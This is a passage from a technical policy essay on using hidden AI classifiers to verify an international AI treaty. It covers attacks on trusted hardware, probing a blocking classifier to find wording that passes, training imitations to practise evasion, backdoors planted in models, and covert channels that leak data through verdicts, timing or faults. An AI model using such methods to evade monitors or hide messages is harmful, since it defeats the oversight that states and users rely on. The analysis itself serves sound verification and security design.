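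### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

Protected hardware can do some of what obfuscation can't do yet. The verifier would encrypt the classifier's weights and release the key to a chip only after attestation confirmed that the chip was genuine and running the agreed software. The chip would decrypt the weights internally, and its operator would handle only encrypted data.

In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built a small version for cheap microcontrollers. A company installs its secret model on someone else's device and issues authorisations that limit the number of queries, because a user with enough answers could reconstruct the model. The protection adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the running time. However, Kiri and colleagues exclude attacks such as modifying the hardware or measuring its emissions, which a state that owns the data centre is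 best placed to carry out.

Several recent attacks need only that kind of access. SecurityWeek describes TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a small device between a processor and its memory and used what they recorded to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD environments. An attacker with those keys can also run AI work outside Nvidia's protection while making it appear to be inside. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes an attack that uses a similar device to feed the processor old encrypted data in place of new. If a chip kept its count of past queries in ordinary memory, an attack like this might reset the count.

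Delivering the key is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden in which an attacker silently redirects a connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. A verifier could therefore check a genuine chip and then send the key to a different computer.

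Developers are still working on the basic tools. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

A treaty could make physical attacks harder by putting the machines in a sealed cage that both states watch. The verifier could also replace the classifier often, since Anthropic retrained some of its classifiers within weeks. Each replacement would make a stolen copy less useful, but probably not useless, because classifiers trained on the same rules tend to share weaknesses. Frequent replacement would also help if spies stole the classifier from the verifier's laboratory, a theft that no hardware in the inspected state could prevent.

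### Why the verdicts must be hidden too

Even if the hardware kept the weights secret, a state that saw the verdicts could learn the rule from them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes this argument about a different problem, in which an attacker teaches a model a secret trigger through the labels on its training data. If a training method can learn a rule from a certain number of labelled examples, anyone with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn it by running the same method. Developers train classifiers on labelled exchanges, and each verdict the inspected state sees gives it another labelled exchange. With enough of them, the state could train its own imitation of the classifier and practise on it.

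A classifier that blocks prohibited requests reveals its verdict by blocking. Suppose it refuses a 1,000-word request because of one phrase. The state could find the phrase in about ten attempts by sending half of the text, then half of whichever part the classifier still refuses, and so on. The authorisation mechanism that Scher and Thiergart suggest for AI chips could have this defect. If the chip receives authorisation only when the verdict is "permitted", the state learns every verdict. Authorising the chip as soon as the classifier has processed the batch, whatever the verdict, would hide the verdict from the state, but the chip would then answer prohibited requests too.

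The states therefore have to choose between stopping violations and hiding how the classifier recognises them.

| How the verdict takes effect | What the inspected state learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the request | Every verdict, immediately | The state can find a wording that passes by trial and error |
| It reports each exchange silently | Nothing, if every report looks the same | The violation goes ahead, and many messages leave the building |
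| It reports silently after a delay | Nothing until the verifier reacts, by which time the cause is harder to identify | The verifier may learn of the violation too late |
| It sends one report per batch | At most that something in the batch caused a flag | The verifier does not know which exchange to examine |

For most categories, delayed reports on batches seem best, because verification is meant to deter violations by detecting them. Blocking makes more sense where a single answer could do great harm, such as a design for a biological weapon. A treaty could use two classifiers, a simple public one that blocks obvious violations and a hidden one that reports the rest. The verifier would have to train them separately, so that the inspected state learned as little as possible about the second by practising against the first.

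Secrecy also ends when the verifier responds to a flag by asking to see the exchange. The verifier could disguise this by also requesting some unflagged exchanges at random. If it requested nine of these for every flagged one, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that any requested exchange had been flagged. But the inspected state would have to disclose nine extra exchanges for each flag.

The classifier's running time could also reveal its verdict. Anthropic's two-stage cascade passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger model, so an operator who measured power use or delays might see which exchanges looked suspicious. One remedy is to run a large model on every exchange, but by the ratios reported for Anthropic's designs, that would take about 43 per cent as much computing as the inference itself, well above the 10 per cent that Scher and Thiergart expected. Sending some innocent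 exchanges to the larger model at random would take less computing but hide the verdict less well.

If the inspected state will not see the verdicts, *fully homomorphic encryption* is a simpler option than obfuscation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The inspected state would run the classifier on its own exchanges using the verifier's encrypted weights, and get an encrypted verdict that only the verifier could decrypt. This would keep the weights secret without any special chip. But in Turturica and Iancu's nuclear proposal it could handle only a very small network, and Bicakci judges it impractical by several orders of magnitude for large language models.

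Encrypted verdicts also have a drawback for the inspected state, which can't see what it is sending. An ordinary encrypted message is hundreds of bits long even if it contains only a yes or a no, and a dishonest classifier could fill the remaining space with stolen text. A *one-time pad* would solve this. Before the classifier starts work, the verifier loads it with a secret list of random bits. The classifier combines each verdict v (0 or 1) with the next bit k on the list and sends

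m = v ⊕ k

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. To the inspected state, m looks like the toss of a coin, but the state can see that exactly one bit has left. The verifier would also have to hand over a commitment to the list at the start. Otherwise it could invent a list afterwards that turned "compliant" into "non-compliant".

### What the inspected state has to fear

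If a classifier's rules are hidden, some of them could have nothing to do with the treaty. The verifier could add a secret category for exchanges that mention a new submarine, and would then learn from each flag that somebody was working on one. It could also build the classifier to report false violations so that it could justify inspecting a site that interested it for other reasons.

The inspected state could examine the program and still miss a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how the maker of a model can plant one. In the paper's first construction, the model checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, it gives the answer the maker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only someone with the secret key can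 produce such an input, so testing will not find one. A person who read the program might still notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides a backdoor even from someone with the complete weights and training data. It applies to certain training methods that use random features. The maker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These methods are much simpler than the training of a modern language model, so the result does not show that every treaty classifier could contain such a backdoor, but it does show that finding no backdoor during an inspection does not prove there is none.

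Under a treaty, the verifier could use a backdoor without access to the inspected state's secret projects. If the same fleet served a public chatbot, one of the verifier's agents could send it a harmless-looking message whose choice of synonyms encoded the signature. The classifier would raise a flag, and the verifier could demand an inspection. The message would turn out to be innocent, and the verifier could call the flag an ordinary false positive.

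Kaneko found that a backdoor cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection if the maker can influence the training only through the labels on the data. Anyone with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the maker used could reconstruct it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret trigger worked for the attacker, but the defender could recover it. When the trigger was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, the attacker could not make it work and the defender could not recover it.

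The result doesn't cover a maker who sets the weights or the random numbers directly, as the verifier could. But it suggests having both states contribute to the random numbers, as the host and inspectors did for the signing key in the nuclear instrument TRIS, and having a third party repeat the training to check that it gives the same weights. The verifier then couldn't hide a backdoor by setting the weights or random numbers itself. A backdoor planted through the labels would still be hard to find in practice, because the inspected state would have no examples of the trigger.

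### Apple's hidden list

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that hid both its criteria and its results from the device that ran it. iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud storage. Apple could not give every phone a readable list of what it was looking for, and did not want to look through everyone's photos itself.

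Apple's NeuralHash program would turn each photo into a short fingerprint that stayed the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. The phone would compare the fingerprint with a list that Apple had scrambled using a key kept on its own servers, so the phone could neither read the list nor tell whether a photo matched. It would then attach an encrypted *voucher* to every upload. Apple could open the voucher's outer layer only if the photo matched. The inner layer would hold a low-resolution copy of the photo, which Apple could unlock only after about 30 matches from one account. Each match would give Apple one point on a secret curve that takes at least 30 points to reconstruct. Phones would also send occasional dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, an Apple employee would look at the copies before the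 company reported anyone.

Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches in 100 million photos. Requiring 30 matches before flagging an account makes such a claim plausible. Even if one innocent photo in a million matched, a library of a million photos would have one false match on average. The chance of it having 30 would be less than 1 in 10³², provided the errors were independent accidents.

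Critics quickly showed that people could cause errors deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software, and others soon made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret program on its servers would reject forged matches. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) also showed that slight changes to photos could stop their fingerprints from matching. Apple had hidden the list but not the program that made the fingerprints, and anyone with that program could practise both evading detection and framing someone else.

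In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) make a political objection to the list itself, arguing that governments could press a company to add other kinds of material and that users would have no way to notice. Apple had promised to include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. It had also promised to publish a hash of the whole list, which users could use to check that everyone had the same list, but not to find out what was on it. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

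Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) later showed in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* how cryptography could answer part of this objection. The operator of such a system could prove that outside groups had approved its list, or that the list did not contain a particular lawful picture, without revealing the rest. A verifier could similarly use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden classifier passes an agreed set of innocent exchanges. At four minutes a proof, one chip could cover 1,000 exchanges in less than three days. The states should fix the set in advance, because an inspected state that could choose the exchanges would pick borderline ones and learn from the answers. The proof would not cover exchanges outside the set, including any that contained a secret trigger.

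Apple's threshold would be harder to copy. At 17,000 false flags a day, the reference fleet would reach the threshold of 30 in under three minutes, so a treaty would have to count flags separately for each user or project. A cheating state could then spread its requests over many accounts. False flags would also tend to cluster during international crises.

### Compromises between secrecy and inspection

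The states could publish the rules and keep only the weights secret. They would have to negotiate the prohibited categories anyway, and the inspected state could at least object to a rule that served no purpose under the treaty. But publishing the rules would also help that state cheat, because a capable state could use them to build its own classifier with Anthropic's method. Wordings that fooled this imitation would often fool the original too. Keeping the weights secret would therefore make cheating slower and less certain, but wouldn't prevent it.

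The verifier could also commit to the classifier by handing over a hash of it before use, then disclose the program itself after replacing it. Cankaya applies the same principle to the inspected state's records. The inspected state could then run the old classifier on its stored exchanges and see what it had flagged. This might expose a pattern even if nobody could find the backdoor in the weights. For example, fifty flags on submarine research under a ban on biological weapons would be hard to explain as chance. But the secrets would already have leaked, and the disclosure would show the inspected state what kinds of wording the next version was likely to miss.

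The inspected state could also check a sample of classifiers before use. Suppose the verifier delivers ten sealed classifiers, each trained separately on the same rules, and the inspected state picks one to open and another to run. If the verifier rigs five of them, the state has about a 28 per cent chance of opening a clean one and running a rigged one. If the state opens nine and runs the tenth, the verifier's best chance of getting a rigged one run undetected falls to 10 per cent, but the state then has nine classifiers similar to the real one that it can use to practise evading it. The method works only against tampering that an expert can see, such as an extra category or a concealed transmitter.

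A third party could inspect the classifier instead, so that neither state had to show its rival anything. CSET's *AI Verification* describes a suitable procedure for military systems, in which inspectors examine the code, then hash and obfuscate it to prevent later tampering. Here the third party would approve the classifier and give both states its hash, and attestation would show that the approved version was running. Shumailov and colleagues also assume that someone has vetted their judging model for known weaknesses and backdoors.

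Rival powers have rarely delegated inspection in this way. According to AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, while 47 per cent of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, which would help when the classifier flagged something. But the body would need experts who could find a well-hidden flaw and were loyal to neither side, and many people with those skills work for American or Chinese companies. It would also be an obvious target for spies from both states.

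All of these compromises depend on somebody finding what is wrong with the program, but limiting the output channel does not. If the inspected state controls the only line out of the building and lets one bit through at an agreed time each day, the classifier can send no more than 365 bits a year, whatever its author has hidden inside. This is probably the best protection against theft of secrets, but it does not protect against a false accusation, which needs only one bit. To defend itself against a false accusation, the inspected state would have to rely on the later disclosure of the classifier and its pad, or on a third party that could examine the flagged exchange.

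## How much does a compliant or non-compliant verdict reveal?

A single verdict carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. But Scher and Thiergart limit only the size of each message, and a classifier that reported on every exchange in the reference fleet would send 17 billion messages a day. What the verifier can learn therefore depends on how often the classifier reports and what question it actually answers.

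### Counting the bits

A verdict that everyone expects reveals almost nothing. If a classifier flags one exchange in 2,000, another "compliant" is hardly news, while a flag is a surprise. *Entropy* is the average amount of information in one verdict. If p is the share of exchanges that the classifier flags, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A flag carries −log₂ p bits, and the first term multiplies this by p, the probability of a flag. The second term does the same for compliant verdicts. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when half of the verdicts are flags, and zero when the verdict is always the same.

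Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic. At that rate, a flag carries about 11 bits and a compliant verdict less than a thousandth of a bit. The average is 0.0062 bits, so the reference fleet's verdicts could carry

17 billion × 0.0062 ≈ 105 million bits a day,

or 13 megabytes, which is roughly two million words of plain text. A classifier that flagged only one exchange in a million would bring this down to about 363,000 bits. If the verifier received only the number of flags each day, it would get a number between 0 and 17 billion, which takes at most 34 bits to write down.

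| What the verifier receives each day | Most it can carry | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every exchange, 0.05% flagged | 105 million bits | Nothing |
| A verdict on every exchange, 0.0001% flagged | 363,000 bits | Violations that a stricter threshold misses |
| The identity of up to 100 flagged exchanges | 2,900 bits | Every flag after the hundredth |
| The number of flags | 34 bits | Which exchanges caused them |
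| One verdict for the whole day | 1 bit | The number of flags as well |

These figures are upper limits, and a classifier that wasn't designed to leak information would reveal far less. The verifier can't read the exchanges, so it learns little from knowing that the four-billionth exchange of the day was flagged. A classifier would approach the limits only if its developer designed it to send messages. For example, it could divide the traffic into blocks of 2,048 exchanges and flag exactly one in each. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048, the position of each flag could encode 11 bits of stolen text. This would produce about 8.3 million flags a day, close to the normal number, and leak 91 million bits. The flags would look like ordinary false positives to anyone who didn't know the code.

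The countries could prevent this by making the classifier stateless, so that it can't count exchanges or keep track of what it has stolen. The drawback for the verifier is that the classifier could then follow a long task only if each exchange included a record of the earlier steps.

### Questions the treaty never asked

A state that chooses the question can learn something valuable from a few bits. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes an American plan from 1978 that would have let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have reported a single signed bit, missile or no missile, through an American monitoring station. But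 ten bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so a sensor that could secretly send ten extra bits would reveal the location of a missile.

The sensor could hide the ten bits in its digital signature. Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained the right ten bits, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average. A deterministic method prevents this by allowing only one valid signature for each message. The weakness in the signatures is real, but the United States never used the plan, and some of the history is uncertain. *Revisited: The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports no known source except Simmons, who wrote some 20 years after the events, and one reader suspected that the missile was really the later MX.

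A hidden classifier could also leak detailed information through its verdicts alone. A secret category for submarines could reveal where a submarine patrols, as well as that someone is working on one. The classifier's author could number 1,024 patrol areas in binary and program it to report one digit of the right number each day. After ten daily verdicts, the verifier would know the area. Twenty-nine bits are enough to identify any square kilometre on Earth, so a limit of one bit a day would protect the location of a secret bunker for only 29 days.

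Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, examined this kind of attack on a system for auditing private computer code. An AI model in a trusted execution environment reads the code and may answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A dishonest questioner could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. Four possible answers carry at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most

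40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

Rowstron considers this limit enough to protect a 256-bit key, but it applies per session, so four sessions would allow 320 bits. A treaty would need a limit for its whole duration. Rowstron's system also gives the code's owner an encrypted log that includes every question, so the owner can check afterwards whether any question was unrelated to the audit. A state inspected with a hidden classifier would have no such log unless the verifier later disclosed the program.

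Testing the classifier in advance would not rule out leaks either. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between finding one prompt that makes a model leak, which is enough to prove a leak, and certifying that no prompt in a declared range leaks more than a set amount. A certificate has to cover every possible input, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible exchanges of 10 kilobytes.

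Even an honest classifier's verdicts can reveal information about the inspected state's work. Under a ban on biological weapons, most false alarms would probably come from permitted work near the boundary, such as vaccine research, and a steady rise in flags could show that a new programme had begun. Similarly, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a series of reports on AI chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might infer from the stored reports years later, using better AI.

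An accurate classifier can still disclose information through its verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies AI systems that debate to help settle a question. It finds that small shifts in their behaviour can disclose more and more as the debate gets longer, while leaving the outcome almost as accurate as before. Whoever builds a treaty classifier could similarly alter its verdicts only on borderline exchanges, where nobody can be sure which verdict is right.

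### Leaks outside the verdict

A message also reveals something by when and how it arrives. If a classifier could send its daily verdict at any millisecond of the day, its choice of time could carry 26 bits, far more than the verdict itself. Cankaya doesn't let the network taps send timestamps, because the last digits could hide data. Instead, each state records when it receives the message.

The simplest defence against leaks through timing is to report verdicts at fixed times. The schedule has to allow for the slowest case, because a late verdict would itself reveal something. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but did not build this. A daily schedule would allow far more time, but the verifier could learn of a violation up to a day later.

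The verifier's equipment could also hide data in the light that carries the verdict by slightly changing its wavelength. In Cankaya's design, the inspected state's relay prevents this. Besides changing the timing, it converts the light into an electrical signal and then produces new light with its own laser, so only the bits get through. The verifier has to accept that the inspected state handles every verdict. The verifier's equipment can detect any change, but the inspected state could still cut the line.

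A missing verdict can also reveal information. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault in the sealed room as one bit and proposes that the states agree on a budget of faults and investigate if it is exceeded. But a fault can reveal more than one bit, because the day on which it occurs also carries information. If the budget allowed five faults a year in a system with daily verdicts, their timing could encode about 36 bits, enough to give the location of a bunker.

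The fault budget also has to protect the verifier. The inspected state's computer has access to the verdict before it leaves the room, so it could cause a fault whenever the verdict was "non-compliant". If the budget allowed five faults, the state could suppress five non-compliant verdicts. The states could reduce both risks by repeating every failed check on spare machines and counting the fault even if the second attempt succeeded. They would also have to set the budget high enough to allow for real breakdowns. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether it came from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and recommends testing the system first to learn how often innocent faults occur.

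Alarms should count toward the same limit on what the verifier learns. Cankaya proposes that the verifier install sensors to detect radio or sound signals leaving the servers. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, but a dishonest sensor could raise one on purpose to convey information.

### Telling the verifier less

Combining many verdicts into one report is the most effective way to limit leakage, but it makes violations harder to detect. With the 17,000 false flags a day assumed earlier, a daily report of whether anything was flagged would be positive every day, even if there were no violations. The daily verdict would instead have to depend on whether the number of flags exceeded a threshold.

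If false flags occurred independently, their number would typically vary by about 130 from day to day. The 1,000 prohibited requests in the earlier example would add about 500 flags. With a threshold of 17,400, the verdict would be "non-compliant" on about three in four days with such a violation, and a false "non-compliant" verdict would occur only once every two or three years. This would be a good result for a one-bit verdict. But false flags are not independent, and a news event that raised them by 3 per cent would add about as many flags as the violation. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, the normal variation would be about 2,900 flags, too large for the violation to be noticeable.

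Capping the number of flags keeps more detail. For example, the classifier could identify only the 100 most suspicious exchanges each day, which limits its message to about 2,900 bits. But the inspected state could use up the cap with decoys, such as alarming but permitted questions from a weapons laboratory, so that the real violation fell outside the top 100.

Delaying the verdict protects secrets that go out of date. A submarine's position is of little use to an enemy a month later, but a warhead design remains sensitive for decades. The verifier can accept a long delay for violations that take years to matter, but not for a cyberattack that is over in a week. The states could set different delays for different prohibited categories, although each separate report would add to the total number of bits revealed.

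The states could also add random noise to the count. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical definition of how much protection this gives. Take two possible days of traffic, D and D′, which differ in only one exchange. A method of reporting is differentially private if, for every possible report r,

P(r given D) ≤ e^ε × P(r given D′)

where ε (epsilon) is a small number that the designers choose. Any report is then almost as likely with the exchange as without it, so the report reveals almost nothing about whether the exchange took place. For a count, it is enough to add a random number from a suitable distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the noise averages about 10 flags, which makes no practical difference to a count of 17,000.

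Noise averaging about 10 flags hides a single exchange very well, but it gives poor protection to a military project that involves thousands. To hide 1,000 exchanges equally well, the noise would have to be 1,000 times larger, averaging about 10,000 flags. It would then also hide a violation of 1,000 exchanges, because the verifier can't tell from the count whether flags come from legitimate secrets or from violations. Noise works even less well on a single daily verdict. If the system reversed one verdict in ten at random, each verdict could still reveal about half a bit of information, and a state that kept the treaty perfectly would appear non-compliant on about 36 days a year.

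If the classifier generated the noise, its "random" numbers could contain a message. If the inspected state generated it, the state could choose numbers that cancelled out its violations. The states would therefore have to combine random numbers from both sides.

### State secrets, company secrets and private conversations

State secrets are the hardest to protect because a few bits can be enough to reveal one and the adversary is an intelligence service. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace*, Harack (2026) thinks that confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments, is probably good enough for information of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial AI models. He would not rely on it for state secrets because it was not designed to resist a great power. For those, he suggests checking the data against earlier commitments,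 as in the sealed room, but in a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) think a system based on such a centre could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

Another option is to keep the most sensitive work away from the classifier. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could expose unrelated secrets. But a treaty that exempted military data centres would not cover many of the uses that rivals fear most. A better compromise might be for the classifier to report less often on military systems than on civilian ones.

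For companies, the size of the secret matters more. Even at 105 million bits a day, leaking a one-terabyte model through the verdicts would take about 200 years. Leaking a customer list or a description of a training method would take seconds or minutes, so companies still need the tighter limits. A verifying government that worked with its domestic companies could also pass the information to the inspected company's competitors. Separate counts for each company would help the verifier find a violation, but would also show what each company was doing, which a single count for the whole country would hide.

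Companies can at least see how such checks work in practice. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. They cooperated voluntarily, but a company under inspection by a rival state would not.

For users, the greater danger comes from their own government. A rival government would rarely care about one person's question about an illness, and differential privacy could hide that question well. But to answer the verifier's challenges, the inspected state would have to store its citizens' conversations, perhaps for years, and the limit on outgoing bits would not stop its own police from reading them. If the classifier flagged a conversation by mistake, strangers might also read it during the follow-up inspection. Ansari observes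 that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A treaty could require the operator to encrypt the stored conversations so that opening them took keys from both states, and to delete them after a fixed period. Deletion would give the verifier less time to recheck old traffic with a better classifier.

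### When disclosure makes an agreement impossible

Fear of disclosure may be the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. States often refuse because inspectors would also see how to attack them. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage, which is sometimes impossible.

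Coe and Vaynman express this in a model of two states, one of which may arm in secret. An agreement without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. G is what the cheating state gains from its new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. The effort costs k, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Inspections increase τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and if those prospects improve too much, that state will do better by breaking the agreement itself.

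The classifier is meant to raise τ without changing the military balance. If it worked, it would make possible agreements that ordinary inspections would rule out. This matters most for *dual use* technologies, which have both civilian and military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* finds that disclosure is more damaging when a technology is closely integrated with other civilian and military activities, because proof of compliance can expose those activities too. AI is an extreme case, since the same data centre may serve a hospital, a bank and an air force on the same day.

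Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no forbidden weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections in the rare cases where they would reveal little else.

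Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. The Trilateral Initiative is hard to reconcile with their view, because it ended when governments lost interest, even though its working group had found no technical obstacle. A classifier that leaked nothing might therefore remove only one of the obstacles to an agreement.

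Daley adds that better technology can make agreement harder. An inspected state that fears what its rival's AI could infer will release less data. The verifier is then less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the treaty in the verifier's country can use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear. To slow this cycle, Daley wants systems that technically separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. The states would test how much information leaks when the verifier asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. Daley considers this approach unproven against a hostile state, even for monitoring chips, which reveals less than reading conversations.

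The states would still have to agree on how much leakage to accept, and no formula can determine the amount. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Negotiators of an AI treaty could have a similar dispute over whether a classifier may report once a day or once a month, and how many faults it may have in a year.

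## How many violations can the classifier miss and still deter cheating?

Most limits on leakage also make the classifier miss more violations. Scher and Thiergart think a treaty may be able to tolerate this. They expect that an effective violation will take many requests to a model, and that finding even one of them would reveal a substantial breach with significant consequences. A cheating state would therefore have to get past the classifier every time to avoid exposure.

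The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the classifier checks a share q of the traffic and has sensitivity s, and the state makes n prohibited requests. Each request then has a probability qs of causing a flag and 1 − qs of escaping. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

| Share of traffic checked (q) | Sensitivity (s) | Prohibited requests (n) | Chance of at least one flag |
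|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 100 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.05% |

A classifier that misses 95 per cent of violations is almost certain to flag a state that makes 100 prohibited requests. The chance of at least one flag depends on the expected number of flags, n × q × s. When that number reaches three, the chance is about 95 per cent, whatever the individual values of n, q and s.

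Inspectors in other fields use the same mathematics. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses almost the same formula for finding nuclear warheads hidden among satellites, and counts the risk of discovery as part of what inspections achieve. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies it to customers who check whether an AI company did the computation they paid for. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work, a customer who checks ten has about a 65 per cent chance of finding out.

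But samples can be too small. With 100 chips producing zero-knowledge proofs, the inspected state could cover about one request in 1.6 million. If it made 1,000 prohibited requests a day and the classifier's sensitivity were 50 per cent, the chance of at least one flag in a year would be about 11 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of a flag within a month, the states would have to check about one request in 5,000, or 3.4 million a day.

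For a flag to count as a detection, someone must also pick it out from the false ones. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards similarly describes detection as requiring two steps. The *selection probability* is the chance that a sample includes a falsified item, and the *identification probability* is the chance that the measurement then shows the item to be false.

Low sensitivity is easier to tolerate than a high false positive rate. In the reference fleet, with the error rates assumed at the start, the classifier raises about 17,500 flags a day, of which 500 are real violations. A committee that read 100 of those flags at random each day would have a better than 90 per cent chance of seeing a real violation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, as Anthropic's did, the committee would see one about once every 170 days.

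### Violations that take only a few requests

Many serious violations would probably take many requests. When Anthropic had a model build browser exploits, the classifiers flagged the work after an average of 27 turns. A campaign against another country's networks would involve many such tasks.

A state with its own weapons laboratories is a harder case because it might need help with only one problem its experts couldn't solve. It could use AI openly for the permitted parts of the project and leave most of the prohibited work to people. Only recognisably prohibited requests count towards n, and there might be just five. If the classifier checked all traffic with a sensitivity of 5 per cent, it would have a 23 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the five.

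The count also depends on what data reaches the classifier. An AI agent may work for hours on a single instruction. If it uses software outside its pod, its traffic crosses the network tap at every step, and the classifier gets many chances to recognise the task. If the agent does everything inside the pod, the tap may record only one instruction and one result.

The cheating state chooses n, the number of prohibited requests it makes. A state willing to accept a 20 per cent risk of being flagged can make four if the classifier checks every exchange with 5 per cent sensitivity, or about 450 if it checks one exchange in 1,000 with 50 per cent sensitivity. Each limit applies to the whole life of the treaty, because the risk accumulates with every request. Negotiators would need to know what a state could accomplish with 450 requests, which would be very different for propaganda than for nerve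 agents.

### Misses that repeat

The formula assumes that misses are independent of one another. Suppose two classifiers each catch half of all violations in testing. The first misses requests at random, while the second always detects half of the possible methods of cheating and never detects the rest. If a state makes ten prohibited requests, all using one method picked at random, the first classifier has a 99.9 per cent chance of flagging at least one. The second has a 50 per cent chance, however many requests the state makes with that method.

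If b is the chance that the violator works entirely inside a blind spot, and s is the sensitivity outside it, the formula becomes

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as n grows, but the total can never exceed 1 − b. If b is 30 per cent, the chance of detection stays below 70 per cent even after a million requests. Nuclear inspectors have this problem with their instruments. According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which is the same every time.

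Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. This means b could be much higher than tests with randomly chosen methods suggest. Deterrence depends on the classifier's sensitivity to the best method the state can find, and its average sensitivity may be a poor guide to that. A universal jailbreak is one kind of blind spot, and a state that could practise on a copy of the classifier would need to find only one.

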